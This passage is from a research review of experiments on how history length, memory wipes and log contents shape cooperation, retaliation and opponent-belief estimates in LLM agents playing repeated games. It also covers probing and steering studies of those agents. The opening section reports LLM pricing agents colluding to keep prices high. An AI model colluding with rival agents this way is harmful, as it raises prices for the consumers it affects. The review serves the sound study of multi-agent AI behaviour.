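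These agents responded to their rival. When a myopic rival kept undercutting it, a patient seller settled at about $1.65 in a typical run, well below the $1.80 that two patient sellers charged. The result with unequal data suggests that sellers need to observe their rival to keep prices high. With another model, GPT-5-mini, differences between sellers damaged collusion less. Two patient sellers raised prices by 57 percent, a patient and a myopic seller by 36 percent, and two sellers with unequal data by 42 percent.

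Unlike these sellers, which responded to their rival, Cahyono's remaining agents often carried on as before beside a partner that rejected everything, perhaps because they had less reason to adjust. A seller that keeps its price high loses customers when its rival undercuts it, but an agent that accepts a summary after the reward has stopped loses nothing, whatever its partner does.

Keppo and colleagues never replaced a seller partway through a run, so they tested whether collusion forms with a given rival, not whether it survives a change of rival. Some simpler pricing algorithms stop colluding when paired with a new rival, because training has fitted their policy to the old one. Language-model agents with fixed weights could react to a new rival only through the contents of their prompt, including the plan they had made for the old one.

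### A new partner in every round

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared agents that kept the same partner with agents that met a new one each round. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a shared pot; the traveler's dilemma, a pricing game; and a trust game, in which one player invests and another decides whether to share the returns.

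Agents that kept their partner saw the last three rounds. Agents with changing partners saw their own last three rounds and those of the new partner, with each player identified by a number. In one version, they also saw the earlier rounds of the partner's past partners. After every round, there was an 80 percent chance of another. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

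| Game | Single round | Same partner | New partners | New partners, longer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

The agents could read how each new partner had recently behaved, so a lack of information about the partner does not explain the fall in cooperation. Giving them more information reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players could sustain cooperation with either fixed or changing partners, but the agents did so much better when they kept the same partner.

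Their written reasoning suggests changing partners were harder for them to judge. A model that classified the reasons found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of these decisions. It sometimes found appeals to reciprocity when partners stayed the same, but none when they changed.

When partners changed, the agents even cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history. They may have failed to reward good behaviour, but they may instead have been reacting to earlier losses. Players have no history only in the first round, before anyone has cheated the agent. In later rounds, the agent's prompt may also contain its losses to other players, and these may make it less cooperative with everyone, as described earlier, regardless of how the new partner has behaved.

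Good experiences with a group do not reliably carry over to a new setting either. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents spent ten rounds in groups where some members' behaviour raised cooperation. When they moved to a new context in round 11, they were not significantly more generous than agents from ordinary groups. GPT-4.1 was the exception, but only after playing in public and in groups where 20 percent of members set a cooperative example.

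The *CoopEval* setup could show whether an agent that has been cheated becomes hostile to everyone or only to the player who cheated it. Because the prompt numbers the players, researchers could find rounds when an agent meets a player who cheated it within the last three rounds. They could then compare its move with its moves against players who recently cheated somebody else. If the agent has lost equally often in both cases but punishes its own offender more, it is distinguishing between players. To test whether it still does so once the record is gone, researchers would have to bring the offender back after the three-round window has passed.

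## Changing how much history the agent sees, and what it says

Tewolde and colleagues found that agents with changing partners cooperated less when they saw longer records. Liu and colleagues found that longer records often reduce cooperation when the partner stays the same, too. They ran the same games with nine history lengths, then kept the history long but replaced its contents. These experiments test how much of the record matters and what it has to contain, while erasing the whole record tests whether it matters at all.

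### More history, less cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In each match, two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt included the moves and points from the most recent rounds, along with instructions to maximise the agent's long-run total and reason briefly before each move. It didn't include the agent's earlier reasoning, so the record of moves and points was the agent's only source of information about the other players.

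The table gives cooperation rates for six of the 28 combinations of model and game, averaged over three runs.

| Model and game | No rounds shown | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 44.9% | 20.4% | 9.5% |
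| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 71.3% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents with no history mostly defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing agents a single round of history raised cooperation to at least 99 percent in all seven models. An agent that defects after someone erases its log may therefore be doing what it does whenever the log is empty.

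Beyond two rounds, more history often reduced cooperation. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "memory cursed" because cooperation did not stay at 95 percent or above. That rule does not require a decline, but in all 18 cases cooperation was 3 to 85 percentage points lower with 80 rounds of history than with two. Larger models were also affected. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game when it could see 80.

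In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9 percent of the time when its history window covered three rounds, but lost most of that cooperation when the window covered five. A longer window keeps old defections in view, which is a more likely explanation than trouble with long prompts, since five rounds take up very little text. Suppose each of two players defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds. A two-round window then contains a defection about 4 percent of the time, and an 80-round window about 80 percent. Agents that react to any defection they see will retaliate much more often with the longer window, and their retaliation adds more defections to the history.

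The averages can differ greatly from what happened in individual matches. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34 percent of the time on average in the traveler's dilemma, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 47 percentage points. Those figures fit one run of almost complete cooperation and two with almost none. A long record may make agents persist with whichever pattern forms early.

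### Two records of the same match

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with an agent that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated less in all five models they tested. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated 4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the other agent. Mistral 7B had the smallest gap, at 31 and 41 percent.

Both agents had been through the same match. The agent with the short record cooperated more, even though it had the less cooperative partner. The short record may not be the only cause, because that agent always had the same role in the trust game, and the game scores its two roles differently. A lone defector gets 20 points in one role and 6 in the other.

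In the public goods game, which pays every player by the same rule, Liu and colleagues grouped one agent that saw two rounds of history with two agents that saw 80. With GPT-OSS-20B, the agent with the short history cooperated 38 percent of the time, while the other two cooperated 5 percent of the time. With Mistral 7B, the rates were 71 and 49 percent. The gap was 5 points for Gemma 3 12B and less than 1 point for the two Llama models, so the length of the history made a clear difference in only some models.

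Liu and colleagues call the agent that sees 80 rounds of history a "grudge-holder". But it need not hold a grudge in the sense used here, because it can still read about the defections. The agent with the short record is a better place to look for a grudge, since it might have stayed hostile after the defections left its window. The averages can't show whether it did, because its partner kept giving it new reasons to defect.

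### Keeping the length and replacing the content

A longer window gives the agent more text and more defections to read. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game log at 80 rounds and replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares cooperation under these histories with cooperation under ordinary windows.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
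|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% | 65.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% | 46.0% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 32.7% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% | 26.4% | 13.5% |

Replacing the rounds with invented cooperative ones raised cooperation in every model, and by more than 70 points in three of them. If the length of the prompt had caused the decline, the replacement would have made no difference. The invented rounds also made the prompt much longer than two real rounds alone, yet cooperation was higher, so a long record of cooperation encouraged these agents to cooperate.

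An agent that depends on the log should behave this way. But the recovery doesn't measure how one agent responds to a falsified record, because both players received invented histories. If the histories led both to cooperate, the real rounds at the end of the log also became friendlier, which encouraged further cooperation. The program also supplied the invented rounds throughout the match, so hostility couldn't build up over a long true record before the record was changed. The full wipe in *Sticky Collusion* is a better test of whether a disposition outlasts its record.

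Liu and colleagues also tried a mixed history in the traveler's dilemma, where players make claims from 2 to 5 and the highest claim counts as cooperation. The 78 invented rounds contained full cooperation and full defection in proportions taken from actual play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 percent of the time with this history and 41.8 percent with a purely cooperative one. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated fully with both, but this may not show that it resisted the defections. It had always cooperated in this game, so if the proportions came from each model's own games, its mixed history contained no defections.

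### What the agents wrote

Liu and colleagues counted defensive words, such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit", and cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", in more than 378,000 passages of the agents' reasoning. With 80 rounds visible instead of two, GPT-OSS-20B used 57 percent fewer cooperative words and 11 percent fewer defensive words per thousand. In the other four models compared, cooperative words fell by 7 to 36 percent and defensive words hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that long records make agents lose sight of future benefits rather than become more suspicious.

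The word counts are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. An agent stuck in mutual defection has little cooperation to write about, so its vocabulary may have changed because its play changed. Some models also mentioned defection in up to about 90 percent of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates, so noticing a defection does not determine how an agent responds.

With two rounds visible, Gemma 3 12B responded to a defection in the trust game by switching to cooperation, hoping to break the pattern. In round 256 of a match with 80 rounds visible, it refused to change course "given the opponent's unwavering behavior". This states a belief about the opponent, though the opponent was another copy of Gemma and may also have been waiting for the other player to change first. In round 500 of a public goods match, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning only repeated the log entry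 for round 499 before it defected again. An agent shown a long history can evidently keep defecting whether or not it states a view of the other players.

### Removing the reasoning, and training a different kind

Writing about the record often made agents less cooperative. When Liu and colleagues told agents to give only their move, cooperation with 80 rounds visible was higher in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The largest change was in Llama 3.3 70B, whose cooperation in the trust game rose from 6.9 percent with written reasoning to 100 percent without it.

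The record could still matter without any written reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6 percent cooperation with two rounds to 1.6 percent with 80 in the trust game. Nor does high cooperation without reasoning always mean forgiveness. Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma even with no history, and never in the public goods game with eight of the nine windows, so it may simply have had a favourite answer in each game. (The exception is the three-round window, where several models jump to roughly their level with reasoning. Those runs may have used the wrong prompt.)

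Liu and colleagues tested whether thinking about the future protects cooperation by training a small addition to Mistral 7B's weights. They trained it on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for attention to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history visible, training raised cooperation from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game, from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma. Some traveler's dilemma runs with other history lengths still collapsed into defection.

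The improvement carried over to games with different options, so the model learned more than a particular label. It may still have learned to cooperate regardless of the record. The selection did not depend on the agents' moves, but 98 percent of passages written in this style ended in cooperation. The trained model then played against copies of itself, which gave it little reason to retaliate. Playing it against an opponent that always defects would show whether it could protect itself.

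### An older result in the opposite direction

The 2024 experiments in *Nicer Than Humans* included 100-round matches between Llama 2, an early Meta model, and a player that always defected. Llama 2 settled into defection within about five to ten rounds, whether its prompt contained only the last ten rounds or the entire match so far. It kept defecting to the end when it saw only the last ten rounds, but when it saw the entire history, it soon began to cooperate again and cooperated fully after round 50.

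The prompt also stated how often each player had cooperated and defected, so Llama 2 did not have to count the defections itself. *Nicer Than Humans* suggests that the causes were a bias toward positive options over negative ones and poor use of long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, tested in the same way, did not change their play when shown more or less history.

The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect because they changed different things. A longer window should make no difference against a player that always defects, so the best explanation for Llama 2's return to cooperation is that it failed to use the long log and fell back on its friendly default. When copies of a model play each other, a longer window can also include defections that a shorter one would have dropped. In the test with replaced histories, four of the five models responded strongly to what the 80 rounds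 contained, so failure to use the log does not explain their decline in cooperation.

Llama 2 gave up a point each time it cooperated with a defector, whereas Gemma 3 12B lost points by cooperating less. Gemma's average in the trust game fell from 8.59 points per round with two rounds visible to 5.19 with 80.

### Agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, varied memory in a population instead of a pair. They placed 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space for 500 steps. At each step, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with every agent nearby. It could always see what its neighbours were currently doing. The prompt could also include up to three past encounters with each neighbour, and the program kept these records even when a neighbour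 moved out of range.

| Past encounters shown for each neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, agents with assigned personalities | 89.9% | 26.0% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| Cooperation, agents without them | 96.2% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 50.9% |

Here, seeing even one past encounter reduced cooperation, whereas seeing one round greatly increased it in the prisoner's dilemma matches of Liu and colleagues. The results probably differ because agents on the plane could already see whether their neighbours were cooperating, so they had something to respond to even without a history. Their records also contained defections that no agent had chosen, because the program assigned the starting moves at random and later reversed 3 percent of the agents' choices.

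The personalities were scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They contained no information about the neighbours, but they strongly affected how agents responded to a history. When shown one encounter, agents without personalities cooperated more than three times as often as agents with them.

Hishiki and colleagues also rated the tone of sentences in which agents with personalities mentioned the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 with no encounters shown to −0.24 with three. In the first 30 steps alone, it fell from +0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer memories more negatively. But the random starting moves put defections in the records from the beginning, so a longer history may simply have given agents more defections to mention.

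The design also makes hostility towards one player hard to detect. An agent had to make the same move against all its neighbours, so it could not punish one by defecting while cooperating with the others. It could single out an offender only by moving away.

### Eliciting a strategy directly

In a running match, an agent's move changes the history that it and its partner see next. Pal and colleagues avoided this feedback by asking for single moves after invented rounds, as described earlier, which measures each model's strategy directly. For each of the five models, the table shows the share of 50 answers in which it cooperated.

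| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Llama's are close to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Gemini's resemble win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

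Pal and colleagues then showed the models two previous rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, four of the five models cooperated regardless of the round before. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, defected if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round. It had always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it saw only the latest round, so seeing one more round made it less forgiving. GPT-5 would cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player in the earlier round, as though the two were even.

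These histories include some that a model would never reach in its own matches, which is an advantage over watching it play. But the method becomes impractical as the visible history gets longer. With ten rounds visible, there are about a million possible histories, so measuring a complete strategy with 50 answers per history would take more than 50 million requests.

### A belief about the opponent or a response to tone

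All these designs show that changing the record can change an agent's play, often drastically, but they provide much less evidence about why. An agent that cooperates after reading a friendlier log may have concluded that its opponent is trustworthy. It may also be continuing its own cooperative pattern, or responding to the log's general tone by cooperating more when the text is full of cooperation and high scores, regardless of who did what.

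In the rounds Liu and colleagues invented, both players always cooperated. An agent should cooperate more after seeing these rounds whether it estimates its opponent's type, continues its own pattern or responds to tone, so more cooperation wouldn't show which of these it was doing. Longer history windows have the same problem when both players' defections accumulate in the log.

The answers Pal and colleagues collected allow a small test of tone. A round in which only the other player defected has the same two moves and scores as a round in which only the model defected, with the roles reversed. An agent that responded only to tone would treat the two rounds alike. Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after the other player alone had defected and always cooperated after it alone had defected. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 also clearly distinguished between the two. GPT-4o defected after both, and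 Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always did. This fits a response to tone, but it also fits grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift.

An agent can also distinguish the roles without a belief about the opponent, since a rule such as "defect after being exploited" produces the same answers. A change of move does not always reflect a change of belief, either. Pal and colleagues added "Play like a pro" to the prompt, a sentence with no information about the other player. Claude Sonnet 4's cooperation after a round in which only it had defected fell from 100 to 10 percent, and Llama's fell from 98 to 0.

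A stronger test would use the invented histories proposed earlier, in which one player always cooperated and the other always defected. If the two players' records are swapped, an agent that responds only to tone should make the same move, but an agent that continues its own pattern or estimates its opponent's type should change its move.

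## Opponent beliefs measured inside the model and in its forecasts

An agent's moves alone rarely show whether it has estimated what its opponent is like, so three teams looked for the estimate itself in studies from 2026. One team read it from the activations of several models, another questioned a model partway through its reasoning, and a third compared a model's forecasts with its opponents' known beliefs. If strategy were only next-token prediction in the sceptic's sense, the teams should have found no such estimate.

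### What a probe can and cannot show

To train a probe that reads an opponent's type from the activations, researchers run the unchanged model on thousands of game records for which they know the right answer. They save the activations from one point in each run and fit a formula such as:

estimate = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W holds one weight for each pair of activation and possible answer, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers test the probe on records they did not use to fit it. The probe is linear, meaning it only multiplies by fixed weights and adds before the softmax, so it can do little of the inference itself.

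A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer in an easily readable form. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains why this can mean less than it seems. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so some researchers retrain it on random labels and see how much worse it does. Probes can also extract a lot of information from networks with random weights. Most importantly, a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Some of it may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which later stages of the calculation never access.

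A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

Probes for opponent beliefs are also hard to interpret, because the game log is in the prompt and the activations contain much of it. A probe could compute the opponent's habits by adding up the encoded moves, even if the model never did so. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which probes at every layer of Llama 3 8B identified with 100 percent accuracy whether the opponent had repeatedly cooperated or repeatedly defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that any method could separate two such different histories, so the result shows only that the activations contain the opponent's moves.

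Researchers can check whether a probe is only adding up the game record by training the same kind of predictor on the raw record, without any activations. If that predictor does as well as the probe, the probe may only be adding up the record. If the probe does much better, the model has probably inferred something about the opponent itself.

### Reading the opponent from activations

Sobotka and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In a repeated game with two moves, A and B, the opponent played A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. In a three-player poker game with 20 cards, the model had to infer an opponent's card from the betting. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

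The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and also asked the model directly for its estimate. The probe was more accurate than the model's own statement in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word test, where they had no trained probe and instead compared the activations with the model's representations of the possible words. An agent's statements about its opponent can therefore poorly reflect the information in its activations.

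In the repeated game, a program generated both players' past moves from fixed probabilities, drawn separately for each player. The agent's moves therefore carried no information about the opponent's strategy, and the probe could not have succeeded by using them. But the opponent never reacted to the agent's moves, so it could not betray the agent, and nobody trained a probe to detect hostility.

Sobotka and colleagues ran the control on the raw record for Llama 3.1 70B, with mixed results. The control estimated how often the opponent played A almost as well as the probe did, since this takes little more than counting. The probe's success on this target is therefore weak evidence that Llama had formed an estimate.

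The opponent's type gives better evidence. In this version, the prompt described two possible types without saying which one the model faced. In one example, the first type played A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, and each B multiplies them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. If the two types were equally likely at the start, then after a moves of A and b moves of B:

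log odds of the first type = a × ln(0.28/0.63) + b × ln(0.72/0.37)

The weight on each move depends on the two descriptions, which changed from match to match. A predictor with fixed weights cannot adjust to these changes, and the control did no better than chance. For the larger models, the probe was right more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama must therefore have combined the opponent's moves with the descriptions rather than only storing the log.

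However, the accuracy of these estimates fell below 65 percent when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out the strategies too. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the use of linear probes was probably not the main cause.

### How the estimate changes as the log grows

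Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the estimates changed by the right amount after each new move. With the two types above, for example, a single A should lower the log odds of the first type by 0.81. They compared the ideal and actual changes across 800 repeated games. In the early rounds, Llama's estimates changed by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between actual and ideal changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the actual changes had become too small. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn.

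In the repeated game, a model that changes its estimate too little after new evidence does not necessarily hold a lasting opinion of its opponent. Each estimate came from a prompt that contained the whole log up to that round, and the researchers calculated each change by comparing estimates from two logs, one a round longer than the other. A model that reaches almost the same estimate from 12 rounds as from 11 is underusing the latest move, but it could do so without keeping anything from the earlier reading.

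A move's position in the log may also matter. In round 15, probes learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations much faster than they learned to read the middle ones. Sobotka and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best, and warn that an opponent could exploit it by hiding defections in the middle of a match. The test measured how easily a probe can read each move, not how much the move affects the estimate of the opponent. Researchers could measure that effect by moving a single defection to different places in the same log.

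Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs about opponents from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. The model put the probability that its opponent held a very weak hand at 17 percent, when the correct figure was 66 percent. Its stated beliefs changed three to six times too much, and the size of the changes barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). An agent's statement that it has lost all trust in a player may therefore be weak evidence of how much the player's last move should have mattered.

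### A weak link between estimate and move

To test whether the models used their estimates, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe's weights to their activations. This pushed the estimates towards a different opponent strategy without changing the prompt. If a model relies on its estimate, its choices should then shift towards those it would make against an opponent who plays that strategy. In the repeated game, this happened in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss 20B was close to chance.

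These models may make little use of their estimates, but the probe may also have identified the wrong place to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the second explanation was important for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. The researchers split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two lists of top features overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27 percent of answers, whereas removing features on only the probe's list changed 6 percent.

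Steering can have a large effect when it changes the right activations. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved Llama 3 8B from certain defection to almost certain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by setting the strength of one activation pattern at a single point. But the pattern no longer controlled the choice when the options had neutral names instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect". When they switched off the five attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) that attended most to the opponent's past moves, the probability of cooperation changed by only four percentage points. Other heads may carry the same information, but this result provides no evidence that the choice depended on closely tracking the opponent.

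Sobotka and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on steering. They calculated which move would earn the most in the repeated game if the probe's estimate were correct, and compared its payoff with that of the model's own choices. The calculated move earned more in about 95 percent of games.

That percentage counts even tiny gains because the comparison used the probability that the model gave to each move. A model that chose the better move 90 percent of the time would still have lost something. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own choices covered 34.4 percent of the distance between random play and the best possible play, while acting on its probed estimate would have covered about 97.5 percent. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only the model's most likely move.

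Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the better move, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but it was much less reliable when B was better. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias depends on the letter and not its position. In an experiment where A stands for defection, researchers could easily mistake this bias for hostility.

These problems are smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so the researchers could not examine its internal state and compared its play only with its stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5 percent of games with two moves and 28.1 percent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, showed little of the preference for a particular letter, and their updates worsened more slowly.

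An agent can choose a good move without a readable estimate of the opponent's type. The probe had the most trouble reading the type when the prompt gave only the types' payoffs, yet Llama still chose the best move 94 percent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen its moves directly from the log and the payoffs. An agent could likewise retaliate without first classifying the other player as hostile.

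### An estimate rebuilt for every move

These measurements give one estimate per move, but in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube followed the estimate while the model was still deciding. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long passage of reasoning, or trace, before it answers. The model played 50 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that chose at random. The prompt included the last ten rounds but none of the model's earlier reasoning.

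The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types is the opponent, and which move will you make? They read the probability of each answer but did not feed the answers back into the game, so the questions could not affect later moves. Listing the types might still lead the model to form an estimate that it would not have formed otherwise.

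The table shows how often the model's top answer was the right type, and the average probability it gave the best move, before and after reasoning. The last column shows how far through the trace the model's estimate of the opponent typically settled.

| Opponent | Right type, before | Right type, after | Best move, before | Best move, after | Estimate settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% | 29% |
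| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% | 88% |

The results for the opponent that always cooperates are the clearest evidence that the model worked out its estimate again from the log each round. From round 11 on, the model ended its reasoning almost certain of this opponent's type. If it had kept that conclusion, it would have started the next round with it. But over the whole match, its answer before reasoning was right in only 1.7 percent of rounds. Even if all of those were among the last 20 rounds, its initial answer would have been right in less than 3 percent of those 20.

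The 91 percent in the first row may be partly due to a default answer. Before reasoning, the model rarely identified any type other than always defect and tit-for-tat, so it may have tended to give one of these regardless of what the log contained.

The model's estimate of its opponent generally settled before its decision, which typically became final only 98 percent of the way through the trace. In round 14 of one game against the player that always cooperated, the estimate settled around the 34th sentence and the decision to defect about five sentences later. Against all five opponents, changes in the estimate predicted later changes in the intended move better than changes in the intended move predicted later changes in the estimate.

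That order is consistent with the estimate guiding the decision but does not prove that it does. The prompt told the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and then end with its move, so the order may partly reflect the instructions. The researchers deleted individual sentences and found that some strongly affected the text that followed, but they did not change the estimate to see whether the move changed with it.

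The model could also choose well without identifying its opponent. It recognised the random player in only 26 percent of rounds but gave the best move a probability of 87 percent. Defection is the best reply to a random player, and this model tended to defect when it was unsure.

### How a wrong estimate sticks

Reasoning helped least against tit-for-tat, where the probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 71 to 35 percent. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube attribute such failures to premature commitment. In round 17 of one game, the model briefly considered that its opponent might be playing tit-for-tat. But within the first 6 percent of its reasoning trace, it switched to the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and it finally defected.

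In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong type, the right answer had appeared earlier in the trace, so "premature" does not describe every case well. In round 10 of another game, the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. It then returned to one of its own old defections in the log, and by sentence 75 it had abandoned the correct answer. Across these cases, the model rarely reconsidered a wrong estimate once it had settled on it.

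This persistence occurs within a single trace. Each sentence becomes part of the context for the next, so an early accusation can influence everything after it. When the round ends, the program discards the trace, including the accusation.

The move does carry over, because it enters the log, where mutual defections make a tit-for-tat player look hostile. After reasoning, the model gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 0.56 over the first ten rounds and 0.43 over the last ten, while the probability of defection rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Someone watching only the moves might think the model held a growing grudge, although it started each round without its earlier conclusions.

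Some of the later errors were also reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible log is identical whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect.

The researchers found hostile words in the model's activations that it wrote only later or not at all. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's activations make it likely to produce. In the game with the premature accusation, "exploit" appeared in the lens's readout 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. Across all games, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" appeared in the readout but not in the text in 70.6 percent of rounds.

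Words about punishment tracked the opponent's behaviour poorly, so they are weak evidence of unspoken hostility. When the researchers divided each trace into 40 parts, these words appeared in 59 percent of parts against a player that always cooperated and in 56 percent against one that always defected. They probably reflect a general concern with punishment in this kind of game, including the risk of being punished, more than a view of one player.

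### Opponents whose beliefs are known

An estimate of an opponent can include what it currently expects as well as its type. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The main opponents were programs that keep a numerical belief about the other player's next move. The simplest learns how often the other player picks each option, and the more complex ones assume that the other player is also learning about them. The researchers could read these beliefs, so they could check a language model's estimates against them.

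The researchers could also distinguish good play from good forecasting. If an opponent will choose option 1 with probability 0.55, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move, so a player can win points with badly wrong forecasts. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on good moves, its average score as seeker against the most complex training opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. A version that was also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move scored better than before training too, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50 percent.

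GPT-5.4 received recorded games and had to forecast the opponent's next move and choose its own. The prompt included GPT-5.4's earlier estimate of what the opponent expected in one test, and what the opponent actually expected in another.

| Belief in the prompt | Best move chosen | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 0.043 |
| The opponent's true belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 0.015 |

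Beliefs taken from other games led to much worse choices than the true ones, so the content of the belief mattered. But the true belief almost reveals the answer. A hider that expects the seeker to pick option 1 will usually pick option 2, so a seeker that knows this expectation only has to pick option 2 as well. The test shows that GPT-5.4 could act on accurate information in its prompt, which is much easier than working out an opponent's belief.

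Working out the opponent's belief was harder for GPT-5.4. In 24 further games, its reports of that belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the error of always answering 50 percent. Its forecast error was 0.059 when it was asked for these reports and 0.064 when it was not, a difference that chance could explain.

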